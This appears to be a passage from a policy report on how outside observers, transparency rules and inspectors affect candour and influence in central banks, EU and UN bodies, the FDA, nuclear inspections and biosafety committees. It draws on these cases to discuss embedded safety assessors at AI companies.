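Greenspan also predicted displacement, in which the real decisions move to a setting that observers cannot see. He expected members to talk one to one beforehand and use the meeting only to announce positions they had already agreed on.

Swank and colleagues built a model of why this would happen. The idea can be illustrated with the same mix of experts as in the earlier example about advisers, half always right and half tossing a coin, except that the public never learns which decision was correct. Competent experts always agree, so disagreement is a sign that somebody is incompetent. If the public hears three committee members agree, it should conclude that each is 64% likely to be competent. If one member disagrees with the other two, the likelihood falls to 17% for the dissenter and 50% for each of the others. All three would therefore look more competent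 if they settled their differences in private.

The same model gives outsiders a reason to distrust closed meetings. Suppose the committee should change the interest rate only if all three members favour a change, and the public sees only the decision. If the rate changes, the public infers that the members were unanimous, and each has a reputation of 64%. Each member's reputation is only 46% if the rate stays the same, because the committee might have been split. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes change the rate when only two of them favour it.

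If every member attends a private meeting beforehand, publishing a transcript of the official meeting achieves nothing, because the committee decides exactly as it would have in secret. If only some attend, they may fix their positions without hearing what the others know. Swank and colleagues conclude that the public is then typically worse off than if the official meeting were closed, although it learns something about disagreements between members who attended the private meeting and those who didn't.

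Meyer's memoir describes such meetings at the Fed. Greenspan used to visit the governors in their offices the week before the committee met and tell them which way he was leaning. Later he used the governors' regular Monday meeting instead, which the regional presidents did not attend. Meyer called the discussion there "a much truer give-and-take" than the committee's official session the next day. According to Swank and colleagues, the governors almost always presented a united front with the chairman after 1993, as the model would predict. But Meyer arrived three years after the change, so his account cannot show whether it caused the private discussions or made them more common.

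Displacement is also unlikely to explain everything in the transcripts. When Hansen and colleagues looked only at the regional presidents, who worked far from Washington and had fewer chances to talk to the chairman informally, their results became stronger.

The United States has tried to prevent displacement by law. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires federal agencies run by a board or commission to deliberate in public unless one of ten exemptions applies. The Fed's rate-setting committee says the Act doesn't bind it, though it follows a similar policy with closed meetings. Under the Act, a meeting takes place when enough members to act for the agency discuss its business together. On a five-member commission, that usually means two commissioners can talk in private but three cannot.

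This definition leaves commissioners several ways to avoid an open discussion. They can circulate a proposal and vote on paper without meeting. They can talk in pairs, or send their staff to learn what the others think and relay offers. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, reviewed the Act in 1995 and found all of these practices, along with a decline in the number of meetings. Its reviewers suggested a trial in which commissioners could talk privately if they published a summary afterwards. Agencies were still voting on paper when the Conference reviewed the subject again in 2014, and it recommended ways for them to be more open within the existing law.

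Much of this evidence comes from officials who are bound by the Act and may dislike it, and agencies may hold fewer meetings for other reasons, such as a lighter workload. Paper votes at least leave a record, unlike conversations between assistants. An outsider who knows how many decisions an agency made, and how many of them it discussed at a meeting, can work out how many it made without one.

The European Union often negotiates laws in private and debates them in public. Representatives of the European Parliament, the Council of national ministers and the European Commission meet in closed "trilogues" to agree on a compromise, which the Parliament and the Council then formally adopt. Negotiators work from a four-column table, with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise text as it develops.

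In 2015 Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, asked for the tables used in ongoing negotiations. The Parliament withheld the fourth column of two of them, arguing that publication would expose negotiators to outside pressure and make agreement harder. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the EU's General Court ruled against the Parliament, holding that the institutions may not assume that disclosing the fourth column would do serious harm. They may still refuse access, but they must show how disclosing the particular document would specifically undermine the decision, and the risk must be foreseeable, not hypothetical.

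The judgment left the meetings closed, so outsiders still could not hear who had offered what, but it gave them a claim to see the text while they might still influence it. In De Capitani's own case this came too late, because the law in question, on the police agency Europol, had passed in 2016.

### Does openness have to cost candour?

The objection that outsiders make people less candid combines several fears, and different rules on access affect each of them differently.

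Committee members may fear immediate outside pressure. Investors could trade on a remark about interest rates before the committee decides, and lobbyists could attack a compromise while it is still a draft. These harms depend on publicity during or soon after the discussion, so delaying publication by months or years removes most of them.

Live publicity also encourages people to perform. Swank and colleagues describe a model by Stasavage in which representatives who know the public is watching propose whatever their own side most wants, to prove their loyalty. Delaying publication should weaken that temptation, since a speech that nobody reads for five years does little to win supporters' approval. It also makes it easier to back down from an opening position, because supporters haven't yet heard it.

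Fear of looking foolish lasts longer. The Fed waited five years to publish its transcripts, and its members still became more guarded. Prat's model, described earlier, gives some reason to hope that people will advise more honestly if observers can also see how the decision turned out. After five years, readers of the Fed's transcripts knew much of what had happened to the economy, but they could rarely be sure what a different interest rate would have done, so a member who had been right to object might never get credit.

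Publishing reasons is much less threatening if remarks are not attributed to individuals. Before 1993 the Fed published its votes and an account that named no speakers, and members still disagreed with Greenspan far more often than they did later. This shows that a committee can publish some of its reasoning and still argue. It doesn't prove that such accounts are harmless, because nobody compared them with complete secrecy.

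The Bank of England has tried to separate free discussion from formal voting in its meetings. In 2014 it published a review of its practices by Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor. Schonhardt-Bailey's *Warsh Review* described his recommendations as an attempt to balance demands for openness with the need for genuine deliberation. The Bank then agreed to publish, after an eight-year delay, transcripts of the meetings where members state their positions and vote, but not of the freer discussion beforehand. The World Economic Forum's *How can we improve central bank transparency?* (2015) supported Warsh's proposal to promptly release the decision, a summary of the reasons and each member's vote, and suggested that minutes could follow a week later.

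Under such an arrangement, the public gets an explanation quickly and can eventually check what each member said to defend their vote, but never hears the earlier questions and half-formed ideas. Members could move anything awkward into the unrecorded session, so the rule works only if the recorded session includes the arguments that decided the vote.

None of these studies tested a confidential observer, so her effect is harder to judge. The Fed's members worried that anybody might read what they said, including politicians and future employers. An observer who is not allowed to repeat what individuals say should worry them less. But she is still an audience, and people in the room may be careful about what they say to her if she advises a regulator or might later work for a competitor.

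Her promise of confidentiality may also have legal limits. Charnock and colleagues point out that courts can compel outsiders to hand over what they have collected, and cite Capital One, a bank that a federal court ordered to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. A lawyer at an AI company could reasonably advise colleagues to speak as though an observer's notes might become evidence.

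### What this means for assessors in AI companies

Charnock and colleagues apply the candour objection to frontier AI developers. They warn that staff may censor themselves in front of embedded assessors, or move sensitive discussions to channels the assessors can't observe. If a developer knows when the next assessment will begin, it may also have time to select documents and influence how staff behave.

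These are predictions, and Charnock and colleagues offer no data on how employees of an AI company talk with and without an outsider present. The Fed's example gives some reason to take the warning seriously, but an AI company differs from a central bank, and the effect there could be larger or smaller. For example, an engineer who criticises a launch may fear her manager more than any outsider.

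For that reason, an assessor might sometimes hear more than management does. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell outsiders on the premises about concerns they have never raised internally, though this is only a prediction. They treat it mainly as a problem of controlling information, but it could be one of the best reasons for a safety investigator to be there.

The Fed studies suggest that an observer would do the least damage while members are presenting evidence. Newcomers seem to have prepared more thoroughly for that part of the meeting, but they became quieter when they had to respond to a chairman who had already announced his view. A safety panel could ask each member for a written assessment before the most senior person speaks, and give the assessments to the observer. Members would then have a reason to prepare and would find it harder to drop an objection unnoticed,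 although they might still write with the observer in mind.

A developer could also measure the effect by admitting an observer to a random half of its safety panel's meetings and comparing how many questions, objections and requests for further tests the minutes of each half contain. It would have to keep the minutes in the same way throughout, since the Fed's transcripts became harder to compare when it changed how it edited them. It would also need to count the decisions that staff made in messages or private calls, on days with and without an observer, because a lively meeting proves little if the panel has already decided.

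## What have observers achieved in international bodies?

International organisations have admitted outsiders to their meetings for decades, so they have a much longer record than AI companies. Four bodies show how widely the rules for outsiders vary. Governments negotiate climate policy under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The International Seabed Authority (ISA) controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) sets safety and pollution rules for shipping. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

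The climate, seabed and shipping bodies let observers watch proceedings. IAEA inspectors can weigh a government's uranium, though they have no seat in its meetings.

| Access rule | Climate talks | Seabed Authority | IMO | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse admission | A third of the governments present | The Assembly of member states | The Council and Assembly of member states | The inspected state, for each inspector |
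| What outsiders see | Plenaries, and contact groups by invitation | Council and Assembly meetings, but rarely the commission that reviews mining applications | Main meetings and their documents | Nuclear material and records at agreed points |
| Whether they may speak | If the chair invites them | If the chair invites them | Yes, and they may submit papers | They can query the records but take no part in decisions |
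| Who can shut them out later | The chair of a contact group, at any time | The commission, which meets in private by default | The body that is meeting | The state, which can withdraw its acceptance of an inspector |
| What happens to a serious concern | No government has to answer it | No government has to answer it | No government has to answer it | The IAEA's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council |

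### Climate talks

Any organisation qualified in a matter covered by the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) can ask to attend the yearly conference. It is admitted unless at least a third of the governments present object, which rarely happens. By February 2015 the UNFCCC had admitted 1,758 non-governmental organisations (NGOs), according to Climate Policy Info Hub. They belong to nine constituencies, including environmental groups, business, trade unions and farmers.

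Governments have never formally adopted the conference's rules of procedure, because they could not agree on when to vote. Since the 1990s they have applied a draft without the disputed voting rule. Under the draft, the conference meets in public unless it decides otherwise, and its president can invite observers to take part without a vote. But governments use the plenary mostly to make speeches and adopt texts they have written in smaller meetings.

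In UN climate negotiations, any government may join a contact group. In June 1998, negotiators in Bonn asked the secretariat to draft a rule on whether NGOs could attend these groups too (UNFCCC, 1998). That November, the conference adopted decision 18/CP.4, *Attendance of intergovernmental and non-governmental organizations at contact groups* (UNFCCC, 1999), which lets presiding officers invite observers to a contact group unless a third of the governments present object. The group's chair can still close it to observers at any time without giving a reason.

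The decision does not cover informal consultations, where governments often settle the hardest points. In 2011 governments recommended that, if a subject has no contact group, at least the first and last informal meetings may be open, but they also affirmed their right to keep informal meetings closed. An observer who attends only these two meetings hears the opening positions and the result but misses the bargaining in between. Governments can therefore move a difficult subject out of observers' sight within the normal timetable and without breaking any rule.

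### Seabed mining

The ISA's Council of 36 states approves contracts and negotiates the rules for mining. Observers can attend, and its session in Jamaica in July 2026 drew more than 200 delegates and observers, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). But the Legal and Technical Commission, whose experts member states nominate, reviews each mining application first, and it meets in private unless it decides otherwise. Under its rules, it should consider opening meetings on subjects of general interest that involve no confidential information.

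The commission's advice is unusually hard to reject. Under a 1994 agreement, if the commission recommends approving an application, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in each of the Council's interest groups, reject it. If the Council does nothing within a set period, normally 60 days, the approval takes effect anyway. This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's procedure, in which the chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. At the ISA, the commission's meetings, which are closed to observers, may matter more than the Council meetings they can attend.

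The chair of the International Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission reports to the Authority's Council after each session. The *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2025), for example, gives the dates of the March 2025 session and records that 26 members took part. A year later, 33 of the 41 members took part, according to the Authority's *Legal and Technical Commission concludes first part of 31st session* (2026).

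Observers can learn from such reports what the commission worked on and recommended. They cannot check whether an applicant's environmental data support its claims, or find out which weaknesses the experts noticed and how hard they pressed the applicant about them. They also cannot see whether members with a financial interest act scrupulously. In 2022, a fifth of the commission's 30 members worked for deep-sea mining contractors, according to Mother Jones' *UN Seabed-Mining Watchdog Doing Business "Behind Closed Doors"* (2022).

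Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a contractor may spend years finding the richest minerals and competitors could use the results without doing the work. But the ISA's exploration regulations do not treat data as confidential if the authority needs them to write environmental rules, except for equipment designs. The commission could therefore discuss much of the environmental evidence in public without revealing a contractor's secrets.

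Even open meetings are less transparent when few people can report on them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin publishes independent accounts of environmental talks, which are especially useful to small countries that cannot always send a delegate. In 2022 the ISA, citing budget cuts, did not renew the Bulletin's contract, and the publisher had to seek other funding. At another session the ISA turned away Andrew Thaler, editor of the trade journal DSM Observer, after admitting him to three earlier meetings. Thaler said the secretariat had decided under new standards that his journal was not a genuine media outlet, according to Eco-Business' *Scientists decry lack of transparency at deep-sea mining negotiations*.

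The ISA also considered draft rules that would have required observers to promote and support its work. According to DSM Observer, many delegations objected that public participation must include people who oppose the authority's work. Their objection is sound, because observers who have promised to support a body cannot easily tell the public that it is making a mistake.

### Shipping

At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), an NGO with "consultative status" can attend meetings, submit papers and speak. For years the main restrictions were on repeating outside what was said in meetings. Journalists could not report plenary discussions or quote delegates without their express permission, according to an Australian reform proposal described in Splash247's *UK, Panama, US and Marshall Islands accused of seeking to halt reforms*.

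In April 2018, the campaign group Transparency International warned in preliminary findings that NGOs could lose their status at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) if they criticised it or reported countries' views. In *UN shipping agency climate goals at risk*, the group later urged the IMO to lift its restrictions on journalists and to write rules on whom states may appoint as delegates.

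The threat of losing status was real. In June 2003 the IMO's Council decided to withdraw Greenpeace International's consultative status, subject to a final decision by the Assembly that November (MarineLink, 2003). Greenpeace is on the IMO's list of accredited organisations today. The Council made the same decision about two legal associations in the same regular review, so this does not prove it was punishing a critic. Still, a group has reason to choose its words carefully when the governments it criticises periodically review its status.

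Governments later agreed to partly loosen the media rules, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO takes first steps towards full transparency*. IMO's *Terms and conditions* for journalists now state that accurate, factual reporting is not a violation and is encouraged. But the IMO can still withdraw accreditation for conduct that falls short of "reasonable expectations of media professionals, including on social media", a standard vague enough to worry a cautious reporter. Anyone who wants to film needs written support from a national delegation or an accredited organisation and must apply at least two weeks ahead.

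According to an announcement on an unofficial copy of the IMO's *Media Centre* page, the Council will live-stream its plenary meetings and open its documents to the public. This would give everyone much of the access that only accredited groups used to have. The announcement concerns the Council, but a separate committee negotiates the environmental rules for ships.

### Nuclear inspections

A state with a standard IAEA safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors audit the accounts, count and weigh items, take samples for laboratory analysis, and put seals and cameras on stored material. They aim to notice promptly if a "significant quantity" goes missing, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly what a state would need to make a first bomb. Inspectors therefore work to a standard both sides know in advance, and collect much of the evidence themselves.

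In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. Samples that inspectors took at its nuclear complex indicated that it had done so several times. The inspectors had not attended any North Korean meetings, and might never have learned this by attending them.

But the inspectors could not find out how much plutonium North Korea had. The IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the agency's board reported the violation to the UN Security Council, a far stronger form of escalation than climate or shipping observers have, but the inspectors still did not get into the two sites.

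States may also refuse some things without breaking the agreement:

- A state can reject a particular inspector, or withdraw its acceptance later, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. Iran did this to several experienced inspectors in September 2023. The IAEA's head condemned the move but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it.
- On routine inspections, the state can keep inspectors away from everything except the records and the "strategic points" that it and the IAEA have agreed on for each plant.
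- It can insist that its own officials accompany the inspectors, provided they do not delay or obstruct them.

Restricting inspectors to agreed points proved a serious weakness in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked declared fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors' findings about the declared fuel could be accurate without revealing the secret programme.

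In response, the IAEA produced an additional agreement in 1997, which states can choose to join. It lets inspectors visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. A state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, for example by covering equipment. But these arrangements must not prevent inspectors from doing their checks.

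### How one government can keep an observer out

A right to observe is of little use to organisations that cannot get admitted. In 2026 the UN opened its Global Mechanism on cyber security, a permanent forum where states discuss how they should behave in cyberspace. Its founding rules, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), commit states to engage with NGOs, companies and academics in a "systematic, sustained, and substantive manner".

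States then blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied, according to Hakmeh and Kaspar's *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (2026). Russia alone objected to 43, and objecting states almost never gave a reason. Hakmeh and Kaspar both belong to organisations that states blocked. The European Union's count, in EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), was 43 of 70 applicants, also more than half.

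Any state can easily block an organisation that does not already have consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council by objecting to its admission. The state must tell the chair that it objects, but it can choose whether to explain the general basis of its objection. The chair then consults informally for up to three months and reports back to the members. The chair can still propose admitting the organisation, but this requires consensus, so the state that objected can block it again.

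The result would have been very different under the climate convention's threshold. If all 198 parties attended, 66 would have to object to keep an applicant out.

Accredited groups can attend the main sessions and speak in a session set aside for them. They can also speak after states at other times if time allows and the chair agrees. At the first full session, in July 2026, 14 groups asked to speak and the chair gave each four minutes, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). They included the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, whose members are 874 teams in 118 countries that deal with cyberattacks. The mechanism therefore kept some outside expertise, but the groups that states had blocked included the EU Institute for Security Studies, which had published research, trained officials and organised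 events for the earlier UN talks.

Blocked groups can still send written comments and organise events. They can also join the mechanism's informal working groups, which were due to meet in December 2026, according to Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). The statement's signatories, some of whom were blocked, consider these options a poor substitute because comments have less effect once governments have negotiated a text.

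### The states' case for privacy and vetting

Governments keep some negotiations private because outside pressure can make agreement harder, the reason the European Parliament gave for withholding its draft compromises. In talks on cyber security, publishing a frank account of a country's weaknesses could also help an attacker.

China made a different argument in July. Its delegate said that countries interested in NGOs' views could meet them in another room and apply anything useful at home, according to a United Nations transcript of another meeting that week. He argued that the forum's conclusions would matter as global rules only if every country could accept them, so it should keep to the practice it had developed over decades. Russia also wanted only governments to make decisions, all by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead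 murky*.

These are good reasons for closing particular sessions and for leaving decisions to states. They are much weaker reasons for excluding an organisation from a plenary where governments already speak on the record. NGOs have no vote in the Global Mechanism, so admitting them does not stop states from reaching a consensus.

The case for vetting is stronger, because observers often have their own interests. At climate talks in May 2016, Ecuador welcomed wider participation but wanted standards and rules for it, according to Third World Network. The Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice wants stricter admission rules to stop polluting companies from influencing the talks through organisations registered as NGOs.

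The ISA faces the same problem. Several bodies connected with mining contractors applied for NGO observer status in 2024. One of them, the Seafloor Mineral Developers Association, applied again in 2025 and listed representing contractors among its aims, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. CMI's *Navigating private sector contractor participation at the International Seabed Authority* found that contractors already have access equal to that of NGO observers, and sometimes better. Contractors join the delegations of their sponsoring states and have their own yearly meetings with the authority.

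Campaigners who want to exclude oil or mining companies therefore cannot object to vetting itself. They can fairly demand that governments publish the criteria, give reasons and apply the same test to everyone. Russia's unexplained objections met none of these conditions, so nobody can tell whether it had identified a real problem with any of the 43 organisations. Requiring observers to disclose their funders would expose many hidden interests.

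### When does access bring influence?

The broadest evidence comes from Jonas Tallberg, a political scientist at Stockholm University, and his co-authors. For *Explaining the transnational design of international organizations* (2014), they collected the formal rules on outside access for 298 bodies within 50 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. They counted access for companies and foundations as well as NGOs, and found that it had expanded greatly in every policy area and world region.

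How open a body was depended mainly on how much it needed outsiders' resources, how democratic its member states were, and how worried those states were about their sovereignty. The researchers also concluded that earlier work's choice of cases had led it to overestimate the importance of a new belief in public participation. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) later found a relationship between an organisation's design and its members' mix of democracies and autocracies in general-purpose organisations, but not in task-specific ones.

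The cyber dispute is consistent with much of this. Oman told the July session that outside experts have information about threats that governments sometimes lack, and Kiribati also wanted to draw on the experts' knowledge. The objections arose in a field close to national security, where states guard their sovereignty most.

Outsiders can gain access to an international body without influencing its decisions. Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015), in *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, therefore surveyed NGOs about their influence. They approached 900 organisations in 2011 and 2012 and received 423 completed questionnaires. The NGOs worked with the central bodies of the UN, the UN Environment Programme or one of three regional organisations (in Africa, Europe and the Americas). Each rated its own impact on policy from 1 to 10 and its opportunities for involvement from "none"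 to "many".

Access was the most consistent predictor of influence. Going from no access opportunities to many would raise an NGO's influence rating by an estimated 1.6 points at the UN, 3.3 at the Environment Programme and 3.6 in the regional organisations. At the UN, supplying expertise and information about people's views was also associated with higher ratings, by up to 2.3 points. Having more staff made no clear difference at the UN or in the regional bodies. Campaigning to the public made no clear difference at the UN and was associated with slightly less influence in the regional bodies.

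Tallberg and colleagues explain these results as an exchange: officials need information that their own organisation cannot easily produce, and NGOs want access to decision-making. In interviews, UN officials and diplomats mostly attributed NGOs' influence to useful knowledge and informal contacts. A French diplomat said that a loud message was useless if it could not fit into the diplomatic process.

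The survey's main weakness is that the NGOs judged their own influence. An organisation that feels important may report both more influence and more access, even if neither caused the other. The researchers found that groups with an obvious reason to exaggerate, such as those that depend on membership fees, did not give significantly higher ratings, but this check would not reveal exaggeration common to all the groups. Access and influence could also reinforce each other, since officials are likely to invite back people whose advice they have used.

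Even by their own account, most of these NGOs had limited influence. About 55% of those in the UN analysis rated their impact at 5 or below, as did about 75% at the Environment Programme. The survey also counted private contacts with officials as "access", so we can learn little from the results about observers who sit silently in meetings.

People who want more than that often join a government's delegation. In the early 1990s, lawyers from a London organisation, the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, advised the Alliance of Small Island States in the climate negotiations, some of them as members of national delegations. In 1994 the Alliance proposed the first draft of a protocol with binding emission cuts. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol included binding cuts, though much smaller ones. Nobody can say how much the lawyers' help contributed to that result.

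Mining contractors also join state delegations at the ISA, and Hakmeh and Kaspar recommend this route for experts whom states have shut out of the cyber talks. Advisers on a delegation can attend meetings that are closed to observers, but they work for that government and usually cannot tell the public what they heard.

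## What can be learned from open committees and resident inspectors?

Some regulators let outsiders get much closer to decisions than international bodies do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks outside experts to debate new medicines and vote on them in public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its inspectors permanent offices inside nuclear plants. AI companies could copy parts of both, and both have existed long enough for us to see how they fail.

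### How drug advisory committees work

When FDA staff want outside advice on a medicine, they can call a meeting of an advisory committee. Most members are doctors and scientists from outside the agency, and others represent patients, consumers or the industry. The company and the FDA's reviewers normally each write a briefing document that summarises and analyses the trial results. The FDA publishes both documents before the meeting.

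At the meeting, both sides present their case and answer questions, and members of the public can speak. The committee then votes on questions the FDA has written, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency publishes the vote count but does not have to follow the advice.

People who attend are therefore much better informed than Ruth, the silent observer in the invented release meeting. They can read the evidence and the reviewers' criticisms beforehand, then hear experts argue about them. The law allows closed meetings only in exceptional circumstances. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) counted 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found only two whose subject could not be determined because the FDA had closed them.

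The people who speak in the public session are unrepresentative of the public. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* reports on a study of transcripts from 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023, which found that 48% of speakers were patients or relatives and that most speakers supported approval. Desperate patients have good reason to attend, but people whom a bad drug might harm in future don't yet know they will be affected. The official patient and consumer representatives may also have ties to industry. RAPS's *Study* reports that at some meetings, more than half had links to organisations with such ties.

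### How often does the FDA reject the advice?

Daval and colleagues compared 298 committee votes with what the FDA had done by November 2022. The agency had acted against the committee in 36 cases, or 12%. They cite earlier studies that found rates of 22% for 2008 to 2015 and 28% for new drugs from 1997 to 2006.

The FDA's low rate of disagreement with its committees is weaker evidence of their influence than it looks. Committees supported 147 of the 207 new drugs in the comparison, so an agency that ignored them and approved every drug would have agreed with them 71% of the time. The FDA's approval rates are more informative, which were 97% for drugs that committees supported and 33% for those they opposed.

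Even this gap does not prove that the votes changed anybody's mind. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may persuade the FDA, or may predict what it was already going to do. The agency might also organise a meeting to get the answer it wants. The wording of the questions varied widely between meetings, and nobody knows how much this affected the votes.

The FDA approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that committees opposed, usually long afterwards. New evidence may have justified some of these approvals, but the FDA rarely asked the committee to review it. Advisers voted to wait for trial results on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results arrived.

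How long a study follows each vote also affects whether the FDA or its advisers look more cautious. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) covered 2008 to 2015 and followed each vote for only a year. It found that when the two disagreed, the FDA tended to be less willing than its advisers to approve drugs. Daval and colleagues followed votes for longer and found that in most disagreements over new drugs, the FDA approved the drug after a negative vote.

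The FDA can also avoid a public disagreement by not holding a meeting. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. The share of new drugs that a committee reviewed before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to earlier research that Daval and colleagues cite.

The FDA held only seven advisory committee meetings in 2025 and went against the advice after three of them, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Jefferies put the rate of disagreement over the previous five years at 16%. At that rate, chance alone would produce three or more disagreements in seven meetings about 9% of the time, so the rise may not mean much. The small number of meetings is better evidence of a change. In September 2025, the head of the FDA's drug centre said he did not think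 committees on individual drugs were needed, though he later appeared to retreat from this.

The next drug meeting was on 30 April 2026, after a nine-month gap. Advisers voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca cancer drug and 7–1 for a new use of another, according to McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. In September, the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide drive to recruit committee members. This suggests the agency still wants advice, though it decides when to ask for it.

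### What the public did not see about aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears the protein amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an independent analysis had found they were unlikely to succeed. Biogen later argued that a fuller analysis showed a benefit in one of them. On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked an advisory committee to review the evidence, and none of its 11 members recommended approval. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three committee members resigned in protest.

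Anyone could follow these events as they happened. Much of the rest emerged from an 18-month inquiry by the staff of the House Oversight Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who reviewed over 500,000 pages of documents and published their findings in *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022).

The FDA and Biogen had formed a working group in mid-2019 to analyse the data together. Over the next year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. Nobody knows the exact number, because the FDA had no official record of many of them. According to an FDA reviewer, Biogen kept the records of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency.

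The FDA's statisticians doubted that the drug worked. They joined the working group at first, but were no longer invited to its meetings after they raised concerns in about October 2019.

The advisory committee then received a single briefing document that Biogen and the FDA had written together. The FDA had used joint documents only nine times before, all for cancer drugs. During drafting, FDA staff wrote a paragraph and asked Biogen to move it into the company's section, so part of what readers took to be the company's argument was written by the FDA. The statisticians saw a draft only two or three days before their comments were due, and an internal FDA review later concluded that the document did not give their view equal weight.

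The advisory committee also voted publicly on a different question from the one the FDA finally decided. The committee considered ordinary approval, which requires evidence that patients benefit. In April 2021 an internal FDA council reacted unfavourably to that option. Three weeks later, the agency told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval, for which a drug need only improve a measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The measure in this case was the amount of amyloid in the brain, and the FDA never asked the committee whether it was good enough.

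People still disagree about how improper this was. The FDA's internal review found no evidence that its early contacts with Biogen were inappropriate, given how badly patients needed a treatment. But it criticised the joint document because the agency's own experts disagreed. The congressional staff were harsher about the contacts, noting that the FDA had agreed to the working group before anyone had done the analysis needed to judge whether the drug was promising.

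The open meeting did help expose the problem. A month later the consumer group Public Citizen wrote to the FDA about the agency's closeness to Biogen, and its letters prompted the internal review. The reviewers thought the joint document might have contributed to the group's suspicions. Observers could see a sign of the collaboration, but only investigators who could demand private documents were able to find out how far it went.

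The advice may also have influenced organisations other than the FDA. Several large hospitals, insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer or pay for the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Aduhelm earned $3 million in 2021, although Biogen had once estimated that it might earn up to $18 billion a year. These organisations had other reasons for caution, including the price of $56,000 a year, so the committee's vote cannot be the whole explanation. Still, they could read the evidence and the experts' objections before deciding. Published advice about an AI model could similarly help business customers and insurers who don't want to rely on the developer.

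### Observers at the European Chemicals Agency

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) helps administer the European Union's rules on dangerous chemicals. It admits accredited organisations to its committees as observers and gives them more to do than most observers have at climate talks.

Under a code of conduct that ECHA (2008) announced, each organisation names one permanent observer for each committee, who can get to know its work and bring an expert on the subject under discussion. Observers can submit papers, read those that the committee circulates and contribute to the technical debate, as long as they respect confidentiality. EAERE (2026), an association of environmental economists, has been an observer since 2012 at the committee that assesses the social and economic effects of chemical rules. That committee meets four times a year.

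ECHA openly addresses the problem that industry observers pose in the climate and seabed talks. Its Member State Committee has 14 observer seats, seven reserved for industry and seven for trade unions and campaign groups, including health, environmental and animal welfare groups. Everyone can see whom each observer represents, though equal seats do not give the two sides equal money or expertise.

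A company can also attend when the Member State Committee discusses its own chemical. It can present its main comments and answer questions, but ECHA excludes it from the session where members decide.

The chair can close all or part of a meeting to outside observers, who are then briefed on the outcome. A briefing is better than nothing, but observers have to trust the person who gives it. Under the European Commission's *Code of conduct for applicants* (2021), which covers another EU group that handles applications, sessions open to an applicant are normally closed to accredited organisations, which get a non-confidential briefing afterwards. Observers therefore usually cannot watch how the regulator treats the company, which was the crucial hidden relationship in the aducanumab case.

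### Biosafety committees

Like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a US institutional biosafety committee belongs to the institution whose work it reviews. The National Institutes of Health requires one at institutions that receive its funding for research with engineered genetic material. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two with no other connection to the institution. Many experiments cannot begin without its approval. OpenAI's group has no outside members and no such veto.

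NIH rules already required institutions to release committee minutes on request. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked institutions across the country for theirs. It reported that many failed to provide useful minutes and that some committees seemed to hardly ever meet.

Since June 2025, institutions have had to post the approved minutes of every new meeting on a public website, with any permitted redactions. NIH also publishes the names of all committee members, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025).

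Some evidence of compliance comes from individual institutions. Florida Atlantic University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* links to minutes of six meetings between June and December 2025. Rosalind Franklin University's *Minutes for the Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025) cover a half-hour meeting that September, which no member of the public had asked to attend. These examples don't show how many institutions comply, because looking only at posted minutes misses the institutions that post none. A researcher could find out by checking the website of every institution on NIH's list.

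Posted minutes may also reveal little about what a committee discussed. Nova Southeastern University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2025) records a five-to-none vote in June 2025 to renew a project on an inhaled drug. The "Discussion" entry for that item mentions only that one member had not yet arrived. Readers cannot tell whether the project was so routine that there was nothing to discuss.

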